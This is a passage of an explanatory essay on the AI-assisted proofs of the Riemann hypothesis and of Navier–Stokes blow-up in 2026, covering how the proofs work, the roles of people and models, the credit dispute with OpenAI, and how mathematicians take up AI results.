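Some consequences of the hypothesis were available at once, because mathematicians had worked them out decades earlier and were waiting only for the hypothesis. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if it holds, the number of primes up to *x* differs from li(*x*) by less than

√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. At one million the limit is about 550, and the actual difference is 130. At 10¹², √*x* is 1,000,000, ln *x* is about 27.63 and 8π is about 25.13, so the count must lie within 1.1 million of an estimate of about 37.6 billion.

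That guarantee adds nothing at 10¹², because computers counted the primes that far long ago and the real difference is only about 38,000. It is useful for much larger numbers, where no computer could count the primes. For 10¹⁰⁰, the same formula fixes roughly the first 46 digits of the count.

Most number theorists already believed the hypothesis, so they could have predicted these figures. But computational evidence can mislead in this subject, because a pattern can hold for every number checked and still be false. The estimate li(*x*) is larger than the true count of primes everywhere it has been checked, up to 10¹⁹, but plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* notes that mathematicians have proved the order reverses near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

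The generalized hypothesis also establishes how many trials are enough in one test of whether a number is prime. To test 91, we write 90 as 2 × 45, raise a base such as 2 to the power 45, and find the remainder after division by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. It is 57, so 91 is not prime, and the test shows this without finding the factors 7 and 13. Some bases fail to expose some composite numbers, so the user needs to know how many to try. Gary Miller based a test on this idea in 1976, and Eric Bach later showed that, under the generalized hypothesis, the bases up to 2(ln *n*)² are enough for a number *n*. That is about 1,790 bases for the largest 13-digit numbers and about 1,530 for the smallest, for which ruling out factors by division could take all 78,498 primes below a million.

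Here too the practical gain is small. Computer searches had already shown that seven particular bases are enough to test whether any 13-digit number is prime, and in 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a fast test that works for numbers of any size without relying on an unproved hypothesis. The proof does not affect bank encryption either, according to plusbeauxjours. An attacker could always have run a method that relied on the hypothesis and seen whether it worked, without waiting for a proof.

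The larger benefit is to theory. By plusbeauxjours's count, hundreds of theorems no longer need to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians who built on those theorems can now drop the assumption from their own results, without having to understand Alpöge's argument.

Some results still depend on unproved versions of the Riemann hypothesis. One concerns repeating decimals. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats after six digits, 142857, the longest block possible for the prime 7. The primes 17, 19 and 23 also have the longest possible blocks, and Emil Artin conjectured that infinitely many primes do. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 by assuming a stronger version of the Riemann hypothesis, one for the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Neither Alpöge's theorem nor the extensions that appeared in November cover those systems, so Hooley's result remains conditional.

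### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated map of the argument, divides the proof into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the hypothesis. These steps come last, but they explain what the estimate is for.

The proof uses a weighted sum over primes and their powers. In its simplest form, each power *n* of a prime *p*, up to a limit *y*, contributes ln *p* × (*y*/*n* − 1). For *y* = 10, the number 3 contributes ln 3 × (10/3 − 1), about 2.56, and the total is about 9.11. The smooth formula *y* ln *y* − 1.577*y* + 1.838 gives about 9.09. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum and the formula never differ by more than about 0.046√*y*, which is about 0.15 for *y* = 10.

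A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave to this difference whose height grows like *y*⁰·⁷. At *y* = 10¹², that is about 250 million, compared with one million for √*y*. The goal of the proof is therefore to show that the primes never exceed their predicted total by much more than √*y*, and this needs no matching limit on how far they fall short.

One side is enough because the Mellin transform turns the gap between the ceiling and the sum into a function of a complex variable, and a zero off the line appears there as a pole, a point where the function becomes infinite. If the sum never rises above the ceiling, the gap is never negative. The transform adds up the gap with complex weights, and the size of each weight depends only on the real part of the variable. The function's absolute value at any complex point therefore cannot exceed its value at the real point with the same real part.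 Since the function is finite at that real point, it has no pole at the complex point, and the zero cannot exist.

In the actual proof, the sum includes only some of the primes, and an auxiliary prime *d* determines which. The zeros of a second function then also contribute to the sum, with the opposite sign, and could cancel the zero that has to be ruled out. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, uses a result called the quadratic large sieve to find a *d* for which that zero is not cancelled. Holtz also shows that the ceiling needs to hold only on average, at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on.

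### The hard estimate

Alpöge says the hard part of the proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Around 1970 Stepanov found a simple proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems, such as the remainders after division by a prime. André Weil had first proved this analogue in the 1940s.

Stepanov proved a limit on the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated zero. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions. A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians had no obvious counterpart to repetition for the original hypothesis.

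Alpöge's proof uses a chain of theta lifts instead of repetition. An automorphic form is a function with very many symmetries, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. To control primes up to *x*, the proof applies about √*x* lifts in a row.

Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how the length of the chain enters the calculation. The argument estimates a Gram determinant, which is the determinant of the table of dot products of a list of vectors and equals the square of the volume they span. For the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2), the table has rows 9, 3 and 3, 5, so the determinant is 45 − 9 = 36, the square of the area 6 of the parallelogram they span. In the proof, the vectors come from automorphic forms at the end of the chain, and there are enormously many of them.

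Liu estimates the logarithm of the determinant from above and below. Let *R* be a scaled version of the primes' excess over their prediction, *m* the length of the chain, *A* the main term, and *L* and *I* error terms. Leaving aside a tiny difference in the number of vectors, the estimates for each vector come to

*A* − 3*L* − 2*I* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L*.

The main terms cancel, leaving *mR* ≤ 4*L* + 2*I*. The excess is therefore at most the error terms divided by *m*. The chain multiplies the excess by about √*x*. After rescaling, Liu can keep the errors below any small power of *x* chosen in advance, which gives the upper bound needed for the Mellin transform.

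The lower estimate generalises the fact that a nonzero whole number has size at least 1. Extending that fact to this determinant requires long sections on Galois representations, which record the symmetries of equations' solutions, and on comparing several ways of measuring the same quantity.

### What Alpöge contributed and what Claude contributed

By Alpöge's account, he set the direction. He had two ideas, one of them new, that worked together in a simplified setting, and he looked for a setting where they could work for the real problem. He was searching for a determinant to play the role of Stepanov's polynomial, and he directed Claude to where it could be found. A timeline Claude compiled for him starts with such a determinant on 6 October. Alpöge dates the breakthrough to a Sunday night, five days before the release.

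He credits Claude with much of the technical work after that, and with one suggestion he singled out for other mathematicians, that the chain should have about √*x* lifts. Much depended on this choice, since *m* in the formula above brings the excess down to the required size. Alpöge also wrote that he has little command of automorphic forms on the larger groups used in the proof. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary, and he warned that it might make no sense.

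This account is one participant's memory from a few days after the event, partly reconstructed by the other participant. As a rough comparison, Anthropic reported that an earlier request to Claude, in August, led to a new partial result about the zeros of the zeta function but not to the hypothesis. Alpöge's guidance may explain the success in the autumn, but so may the extra weeks of work or a stronger model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that he could not tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, and guessed that it was some of both.

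Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the search through chess moves that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The comparison fits Alpöge's account poorly. A large search may well have filled in the technical steps, but the overall plan came from Alpöge recognising and pursuing an analogy with Stepanov's proof.

### Two weeks of digestion

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their verdict, and a 265-page version the next day. The guide, written with three AI systems to help people study the proof, is in the style of classical number theory. It works out the simplest case in full and lists the published results on which the Lean code relies. A reader can follow the argument from the main inequality, which is the hard estimate, to the Riemann hypothesis. But the inequality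 rests on thirteen numbered hypotheses that the guide does not prove, and for those the reader has to trust the Lean code.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted the compact edition after a run of about five hours. On the day of the original proof's release, Scott Aaronson had predicted that distilling the ideas would take years. Shortening the code took five days, but that is only a start on distilling the ideas.

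Other people used software to map the original archive. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* breaks the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* colours every file by the area of mathematics a classifier predicts for it, but these predictions agree with a language model's reading of the same files only about half the time. Maps like these help people navigate the code, but the low agreement makes the colours a weak guide to the mathematics.

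Baiying Liu of Purdue University has written the most complete account so far. Liu posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 27 November and then a proof of the generalized hypothesis that is about 700 pages long. It follows the readable edition of Sernau's code, but it relies only on published mathematics and never refers to the Lean files. So the ideas in a formal proof that nobody had explained became a conventional paper within days. AI systems helped Liu with drafting, reasoning and auditing.

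The Lean certificates do not cover Liu's text, so it could contain mistakes that the code does not. Liu thanks Kaiwen Jin for pointing out one error. A mistake in the paper would no longer put the theorem in doubt, but it would matter a great deal to a reader trying to learn the method.

On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians packed the main lecture theatre of the Cambridge mathematics department to hear Jack Thorne, a number theorist there, talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The turnout is good evidence that they wanted an explanation, but much weaker evidence of how much of it they could reconstruct afterwards.

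Holtz's paper followed on 2 December. It builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein and gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an averaged bound on primes. It also restates the remaining estimate in a simpler form but does not prove it.

Rubinstein and Holtz both stop at the same difficulty. Analytic number theorists can follow the part of the proof that turns a bound on primes into a statement about zeros, which is now short and familiar. But the bound itself depends on a chain of theta lifts, long estimates and Galois representations, and few people are expert in all of these. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine on the day of the release that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Alpöge admitted that he lacked expertise in part of it, which suggests how far the difficulty extends.

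### Which ideas are new, and who has used them

Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. According to Zador, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Liu's list of references supports this, since most of the works cited for the argument are years or decades old. The connection does seem new. Theta lifts and determinants were both established tools, and Alpöge's contribution with Claude was to use a long chain of lifts in place of Stepanov's repeated zeros.

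Mathematicians reused that idea within nine days of Alpöge's release. He had written that he expected the method to reach further versions of the hypothesis, and on 29 November Liu and the company Axiom Math independently posted extensions to the zeta functions of two families of number systems, the totally real fields and the CM fields. If *a* and *b* are fractions, the numbers *a* + *b*√2 form a totally real field and the numbers *a* + *bi* form a CM field. Liu and Axiom both used the theta-lift determinant strategy but adapted it differently. Liu enlarged a given field to a CM field and then descended from it. Axiom proved the totally real case first, using a formula about averages, and deduced the CM case from it.

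This would be substantial evidence of understanding on Avigad's account, which treats understanding as ability, because people who can extend a method by two routes to cases its inventor did not cover have learned more than the truth of a theorem. But Axiom's main business is AI that does mathematics, and AI systems helped Liu write the original exposition, so some of the ability may belong to the combination of people and models. Both papers also prove further cases of the same hypothesis, so a stronger sign that the method had spread would be a number theorist using chains of theta lifts on a different kind of problem.

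## Do AI proofs bypass the community's work or depend on it?

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied mostly on published tools, which he had spent months trying to combine. Other machine proofs seem to depend much less on other people's work. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days, as if a machine could skip the slow work of building on other mathematicians' partial results.

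An AI system can depend on mathematicians for results they have published, ideas they have shared but not published, and their judgment of which problems are worth solving. All three matter in the Navier–Stokes case, and the people involved still disagree about the unpublished ideas.

### What it means for a fluid to blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. A solution blows up if the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity *v* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *v*², then at time *t* it equals 1/(1 − *t*), which is 10 at *t* = 0.9, 100 at *t* = 0.99 and infinite at *t* = 1. In a fluid, viscosity (internal friction) works against this by smoothing out differences in speed.

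No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blow-up marks a point where the equations stop describing the fluid. Such a blow-up has little practical importance. Tao (2026) pointed out on 3 September that engineers already know how far they can trust fluid simulations, and that a theoretical blow-up would not change how anyone models the weather.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official statement, by Charles Fefferman, offers four versions, and proving any one of them settles the problem. In two of them, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. In the other two, a smooth flow can break down while a smooth outside force acts on it.

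The force has to be smooth because one that became infinite could make the problem trivial. For example, a push of strength 1/(1 − *t*)² drives any object to infinite speed at *t* = 1. A smooth force stays finite, so the fluid's own motion has to produce the infinite speed. But the force can keep correcting the flow right up to the blow-up. If the force could stop earlier and the fluid still blew up, the flow at that moment would be the starting point for an unforced blow-up. A forced example therefore settles the official problem but leaves open whether an unforced fluid can blow up.

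### The human programme

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. The simulation appeared to blow up, and Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved that such a flow does. But their fluid was bounded by a wall, which the Millennium problem doesn't have.

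Some partial results ruled out approaches. *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (Tao, 2014) constructs a modified equation that conserves energy in the same way as the real one and obeys nearly all the same general estimates, yet has solutions that blow up. A proof that solutions of the real equation stay smooth would therefore need to use something more specific than those estimates.

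Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's former doctoral student, developed a different approach in his 2021 dissertation. He and Córdoba built a flow from infinitely many layers of waves. For example, the first layer might be a wave of height 0.1 and frequency 100, so its steepest slope is 10. The second has height 0.01 and frequency 10,000, for a slope of 100, and the third has height 0.001 and frequency 1,000,000, for a slope of 1,000. The heights add up to less than 0.112, but the slopes grow without limit. For the Euler equations, infinitely steep changes in velocity are enough for a blow-up.

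Laín-Sanclemente, who works with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, explains in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026) how each layer strengthens the next. The outside force introduces a small new layer, and the previous layer stretches it until it is strong enough to stretch the next one. Each layer is smaller than the last and grows in less time, so infinitely many fit into a finite period. The layers satisfy the equations only approximately, and the force makes up the difference.

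The difficulty was that infinitely many small corrections can add up to a rough force. In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a force that was not fully smooth. With Fan Zheng, they extended the method to a fluid with weakened viscosity in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (2024).

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up the programme with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. Progress was slow for most of a year. By 22 August 2026 they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, although Buckmaster called the first version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. They released it on 7 September with similar results for two simpler fluid models. Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible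 porous medium* that their method was likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

### Eighty-eight hours

About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that it had solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began the effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of each open problem, along with some easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

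One of the easier questions was whether an unforced Euler flow can blow up. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a proof that it can. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof to work from, and shared each group's most useful findings with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The written proof has 166 pages and the Lean code has 616,000 lines (Gamburd 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*).

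The agents used the published literature heavily. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* cites several papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and notes that they also used one layer to amplify a smaller one. It also cites work on growing waves in moving fluids by people who were not trying to solve the Millennium problem. The references do not prove that the agents relied on each paper during the search, but the models had learned from mathematical literature and could look up more of it. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

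However, the agents did more than complete the human programme. The forced Navier–Stokes proof uses more than stacked layers. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, describe it as a collapsing vortex combined with small oscillations. The vortex alone would need a force that becomes infinite, but the oscillations compensate so that only a smooth force remains. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that forcing was a promising route, but the agents still had to find a construction that worked against full viscosity.

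The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test of how much a prover could do without the community's work. Gamburd reports that Sarnak would give the prover no outside data or theory and ask it to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement about the size of certain whole numbers that mathematicians proved in the 1970s using a great deal of modern theory. Sarnak expects the prover to fail. Almost any mathematician who had never studied earlier work would also fail, so the test is a better measure of how much mathematics depends on accumulated theory than of a weakness peculiar to AI.

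### The unforced proofs of November

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. They also released a proof with Matei Coiculescu for the unforced Euler equations, a case OpenAI's agents had already settled in September. They used AI heavily for both proofs and checked both in Lean.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the month's results by how well people had digested them. He put the Euler paper first because it was written for people to read. The Navier–Stokes paper had a clear strategy, but the writing needed more work. Specialists had expected that strategy to succeed. It uses a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies close to it.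 Chen and Hou had likewise combined numerical estimates with rigorous analysis in their proof for the cylinder.

### Who knew what

In a statement published with his results on 7 September, Buckmaster wrote that by 3 September Alpöge had received tips that news of their progress had reached OpenAI. On a call three days later, people at OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had proved a blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations. The word "forced" alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*. He had not seen OpenAI's proof and wrote that he did not know how the model had found it. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that he also asked whether the model had learned from his private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He said that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had proposed that Buckmaster write up the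 Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says it contacted them after finishing to offer a joint announcement, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the pair released it. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler equations and does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

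OpenAI's denials about training data differ in strength. Its announcement says the company did not access specific user data to solve the problem, but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* quotes a stronger denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's uncertainty concerns older data. Those two months include August, when Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained their Euler proof.

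The choice of the forced problem is weaker evidence of a leak than Buckmaster suggests. Two of the four official versions allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave its agents all four. But outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's assurances, because the evidence is in its own records. Even on OpenAI's account, the two mathematicians' unpublished work affected what the company did, because a rumour that someone had solved a Millennium problem helped persuade it to try. The rumour was wrong, as the two had not yet solved Navier–Stokes.

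### Why unpublished ideas need credit

Thurston argued that mathematical ideas spread fastest in conversation, and this case supports him. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of the September work to Tao in half an hour by phone. People can talk like this before they publish because they expect others to credit the source of an idea.

Mathematicians have not always shared their results openly. Gamburd recalls that in the sixteenth century Tartaglia revealed his solution of the cubic equation to Cardano only under an oath of secrecy, and that Newton later hid his calculus from Leibniz in an anagram. Academies and journals then gave people a reason to publish by crediting whoever printed a result first. Gamburd fears that AI could push mathematicians back towards secrecy.

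An AI company changes the risk because it can act on a hint quickly. A mathematician who hears of a rival's promising approach may need months to catch up, whereas OpenAI needed less than a week. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Tao wrote that even a rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project reaches its potential. He worried that people would stop sharing promising research directions.

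The risk extends to anyone who uses a company's model to develop an idea. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), identified this as the main question of trust for AI-assisted science. Torres describes a similar allegation by Andreas Thom, who works on infinite groups. Thom and Gábor Kun believe that OpenAI's model absorbed their ChatGPT discussions before it proved the existence of a non-sofic group, a type of infinite group that nobody had been sure existed. The public evidence so far does not settle the allegation. But researchers who only suspect this may keep their drafts to themselves, so Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, wants an academic consortium that could guarantee confidentiality.

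### Erdős's problems, old answers and new ones

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, collects in an online database. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that were listed as open. He deleted the announcement after Bloom replied that the model had found published papers that already solved them. "Open" in the database meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

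GPT-5 was useful in these cases because it recovered results that the community had lost track of, though it proved nothing new. One person cannot read everything that might be relevant to a thousand problems, and authors do not always mention that a theorem answers one of Erdős's questions.

Models did later solve some of the problems for the first time. One of them, number 1196, concerns primitive sets, such as {6, 10, 15}, in which no number divides another. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1968 that if all the members of a primitive set are large, the sum of 1/(*a* ln *a*) over its members *a* can be at most slightly above 1. AI Beat's *The Wrong First Move* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro proved this after a 23-year-old amateur gave it a single prompt.

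The proof uses a random walk that starts at a large number and moves each time to a smaller number that divides it. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 6 with probability 28%, to 4 with probability 44% and to 3 with probability 28%. These probabilities come from the von Mangoldt weights, which give each power of a prime *p* the weight ln *p*. The weights of the divisors 2, 3 and 4 add up to ln 12, so dividing each by ln 12 gives probabilities that add up to 1. The walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set, because every later number divides the earlier ones. The chances of visiting the members therefore add up to at most 1, and the chance of visiting *a* is about 1/(*a* ln *a*).

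According to AI Beat, number theorists had looked at the weights this way for ninety years but had never applied the idea to this problem. The solution was new, though the model took its main tool from the literature.

Bloom's database labels a problem "proved" or "disproved" whether the solution is old or new. It also marks problems that have a Lean proof and has notes on who did what. By January 2026 Tao was keeping a companion list of AI contributions, which separated solutions with no known precedent from those for which someone had later found an earlier solution, and listed literature searches separately. An entry could move from the first group to the second when someone found an old paper, so a claim that a solution is new remains provisional.

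A model that produces an old proof may be recalling a text from its training data or may have found the argument itself, and it is often impossible to tell which from the proof alone. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's models had learned anything from Buckmaster's drafts.

People also posed all these problems, though the models found their own routes to the answers. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, describes how an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026. Erdős had posed it in 1946, and it concerned how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. The answer impressed people partly because eighty years of attempts had failed. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's newest model was not yet posing interesting conjectures.

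### What AI takes and what it gives back

Gamburd compares the open mathematical literature to common land and the leading AI models to the landowners who enclosed it. But every mathematician uses the literature freely, and applying a theorem does not use it up. This objection is convincing for published results. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa lost no part of their method when the agents used it, and far more people have now heard of it.

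Open problems are different, because solving one removes it. Tao described the supply of good problems as being mined in a "non-renewable" way. People had developed new methods during their long struggle with the Navier–Stokes problem, and five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. A human can have this effect too, as Thurston did in foliations, but he took four or five years, and his competitors could ask him what he was thinking. Solutions can also raise new problems, so the supply shrinks only if AI solves good problems faster than people find new ones in the solutions.

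The agents drew on other mathematicians' work, and other mathematicians are now drawing on their proof. OpenAI published the written proof and the Lean code, and Lei and Ren have already used two ideas from them in their own proof. One idea lets them alter part of the vortex without disturbing the flow further out. The other uses two families of small waves whose average effect cancels the vortex's leftover error. Lei and Ren also removed three stages of the original construction and replaced an infinite series of corrections with a finite procedure. They had previously written a two-part explanation of OpenAI's proof, so readers now have several ways to understand it.

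The agents' failed attempts could also be useful. A group of mathematicians who worked on a problem for years would describe their dead ends in seminars and pass them on to students. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and any findings left out of the final proof will help others only if OpenAI releases them.

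## Do mathematicians build on results that AI finds?

Lei and Ren took two ideas from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and wrote a simpler proof of their own. This is an example of uptake, meaning later work by other people that uses a result or its method. Uptake is the most direct sign that a result has become part of a shared practice, because people have to find a result, trust it and usually understand some of it before they can build on it. But Navier–Stokes is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so this case may not be typical of the hundreds of less famous results that AI systems produced in 2026.

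### How to recognise uptake

The simplest way to measure whether mathematicians build on a theorem is to count the papers that cite it. This measure is weak because people can quote a theorem without having learned its proof, as many did with Thurston's theorem on three-dimensional spaces. Stronger signs include a shorter proof, an improved version of the theorem, a use of the same method on a different problem, a new definition that others adopt, and a lecture or course on the theorem.

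*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) uses an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher that helps to rank these signs. Kitcher described a mathematical practice as a combination of a language, accepted statements, accepted ways of reasoning, questions considered important, and general standards, such as what counts as rigorous. In his view, mathematics progresses through changes to the whole combination, not just additions to the accepted statements. A paper that cites a machine's theorem shows that the theorem has joined the accepted statements. If people start using the theorem's method on other problems, their ways of reasoning have changed too.

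Follow-up papers are weaker evidence than they used to be that somebody understood the earlier work, because an AI system may have written them. Hadari and Koberda report that one of them gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper in September 2026 and came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. The author had disclosed some help from AI, but too vaguely to show how much the author had thought about the mathematics. Hadari and Koberda conclude that such a paper supplies proofs and results without showing that a person engaged with them in the usual way.

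Even a few follow-ups may be a good response to a result that interests few people. Ernest Ryu told Quanta Magazine that before he used ChatGPT on an optimization question from 1983, he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. If two of them later used his method, that would be impressive uptake for a result of this size.

A bigger limitation is that most of these results date from July 2026 or later, and a mathematician can easily spend a year learning a method and another year getting a paper published. Cohen's technique of forcing also spread slowly at first. Early uptake therefore favours results that experts can use with tools they already have. A result that nobody has built on after a few months may still turn out to be useful. Publicity may also explain part of any burst of papers in the first few weeks.

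### Counts of solved problems

Counting solved problems is much easier than measuring how much mathematicians build on the solutions. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, considered both and found the value of AI's contributions to mathematics hard to quantify. It suggested a crude measure instead, how quickly problems on existing lists get solved, such as Hilbert's list and a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Because people drew up these lists in advance, nobody can raise the score by choosing easy problems afterwards.

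djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then looked at how many had been settled. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and people working with them settled 32 of the top 100. That is more than mathematicians settled from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

djbinder also found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 of 372 problems. These figures don't support the common belief that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which several events in July encouraged. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recounts that people announced within eight days that two conjectures were false, one 30 years old and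 the other 153.

Whether a result is a proof or a counterexample affects how likely mathematicians are to build on it. A proof that a statement always holds usually has to explain something about every case, so it is more likely to contain a general method, while a counterexample can consist of one strange object. Some counterexamples still lead to a lot of new mathematics, as Poincaré's dodecahedral space did when it set off a century of topology. Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which an OpenAI model disproved in May, implied that the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among *n* points in the plane, grows hardly faster than *n* itself. Since that is false, mathematicians can now ask how fast the number does grow, and a theorem from 1984 shows that it grows no faster than about *n*⁴ᐟ³.

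According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of the Erdős problems in Thomas Bloom's database changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but some of the solutions were years old. The djbinder count covers only the 100 problems that papers mention most. Papers mention a problem often when many people care about it or when other theorems depend on it, so these are the problems whose solutions mathematicians were best prepared to use. Mathematicians are likely to use typical AI results less than these solutions.

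### Who has read the 722 manuscripts?

OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts about 372 of them, or roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have completely solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. The typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the results, and in November Xena estimated that about 45% of the papers had checkable code.

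OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. So at least some of the manuscripts were being checked closely, although models can do this checking too.

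The sign error spoiled three papers because the model builds on its own results. It also did this in its solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm could always tell if an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. (This one does, with *x* = 3 and *y* = 5.) The 62-page proof relies on two other new manuscripts from the same release, so a reader who wants to follow all of it has to read those too.

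Reading takes a lot of expert time. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten problems in the second round of First Proof. At the same ratio of three mathematicians per problem, OpenAI's 372 problems would require more than 1,100 mathematicians, each working in the right specialty. The comparison is rough because the Harvard graders judged several answers to each problem.

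Some experts read the manuscripts closest to their own work within days. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' comments in the first days after the solutions appeared, including one from Roman Sauer. One of his favourite techniques is to replace a space with a layered object borrowed from another field. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. He found the technique, and both papers, in OpenAI's solutions of two problems that seemed to him as far apart as they could be. The model had built on his work, so he could recognise the idea and is well placed to explain it to others.

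People without such a personal connection have more trouble using these results. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited anyone from students to professors to help rewrite OpenAI's manuscripts, and asked for volunteers to review particular subjects. They described the manuscripts as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations. The project shows that mathematicians want to use the results but often can't with the manuscripts as written.

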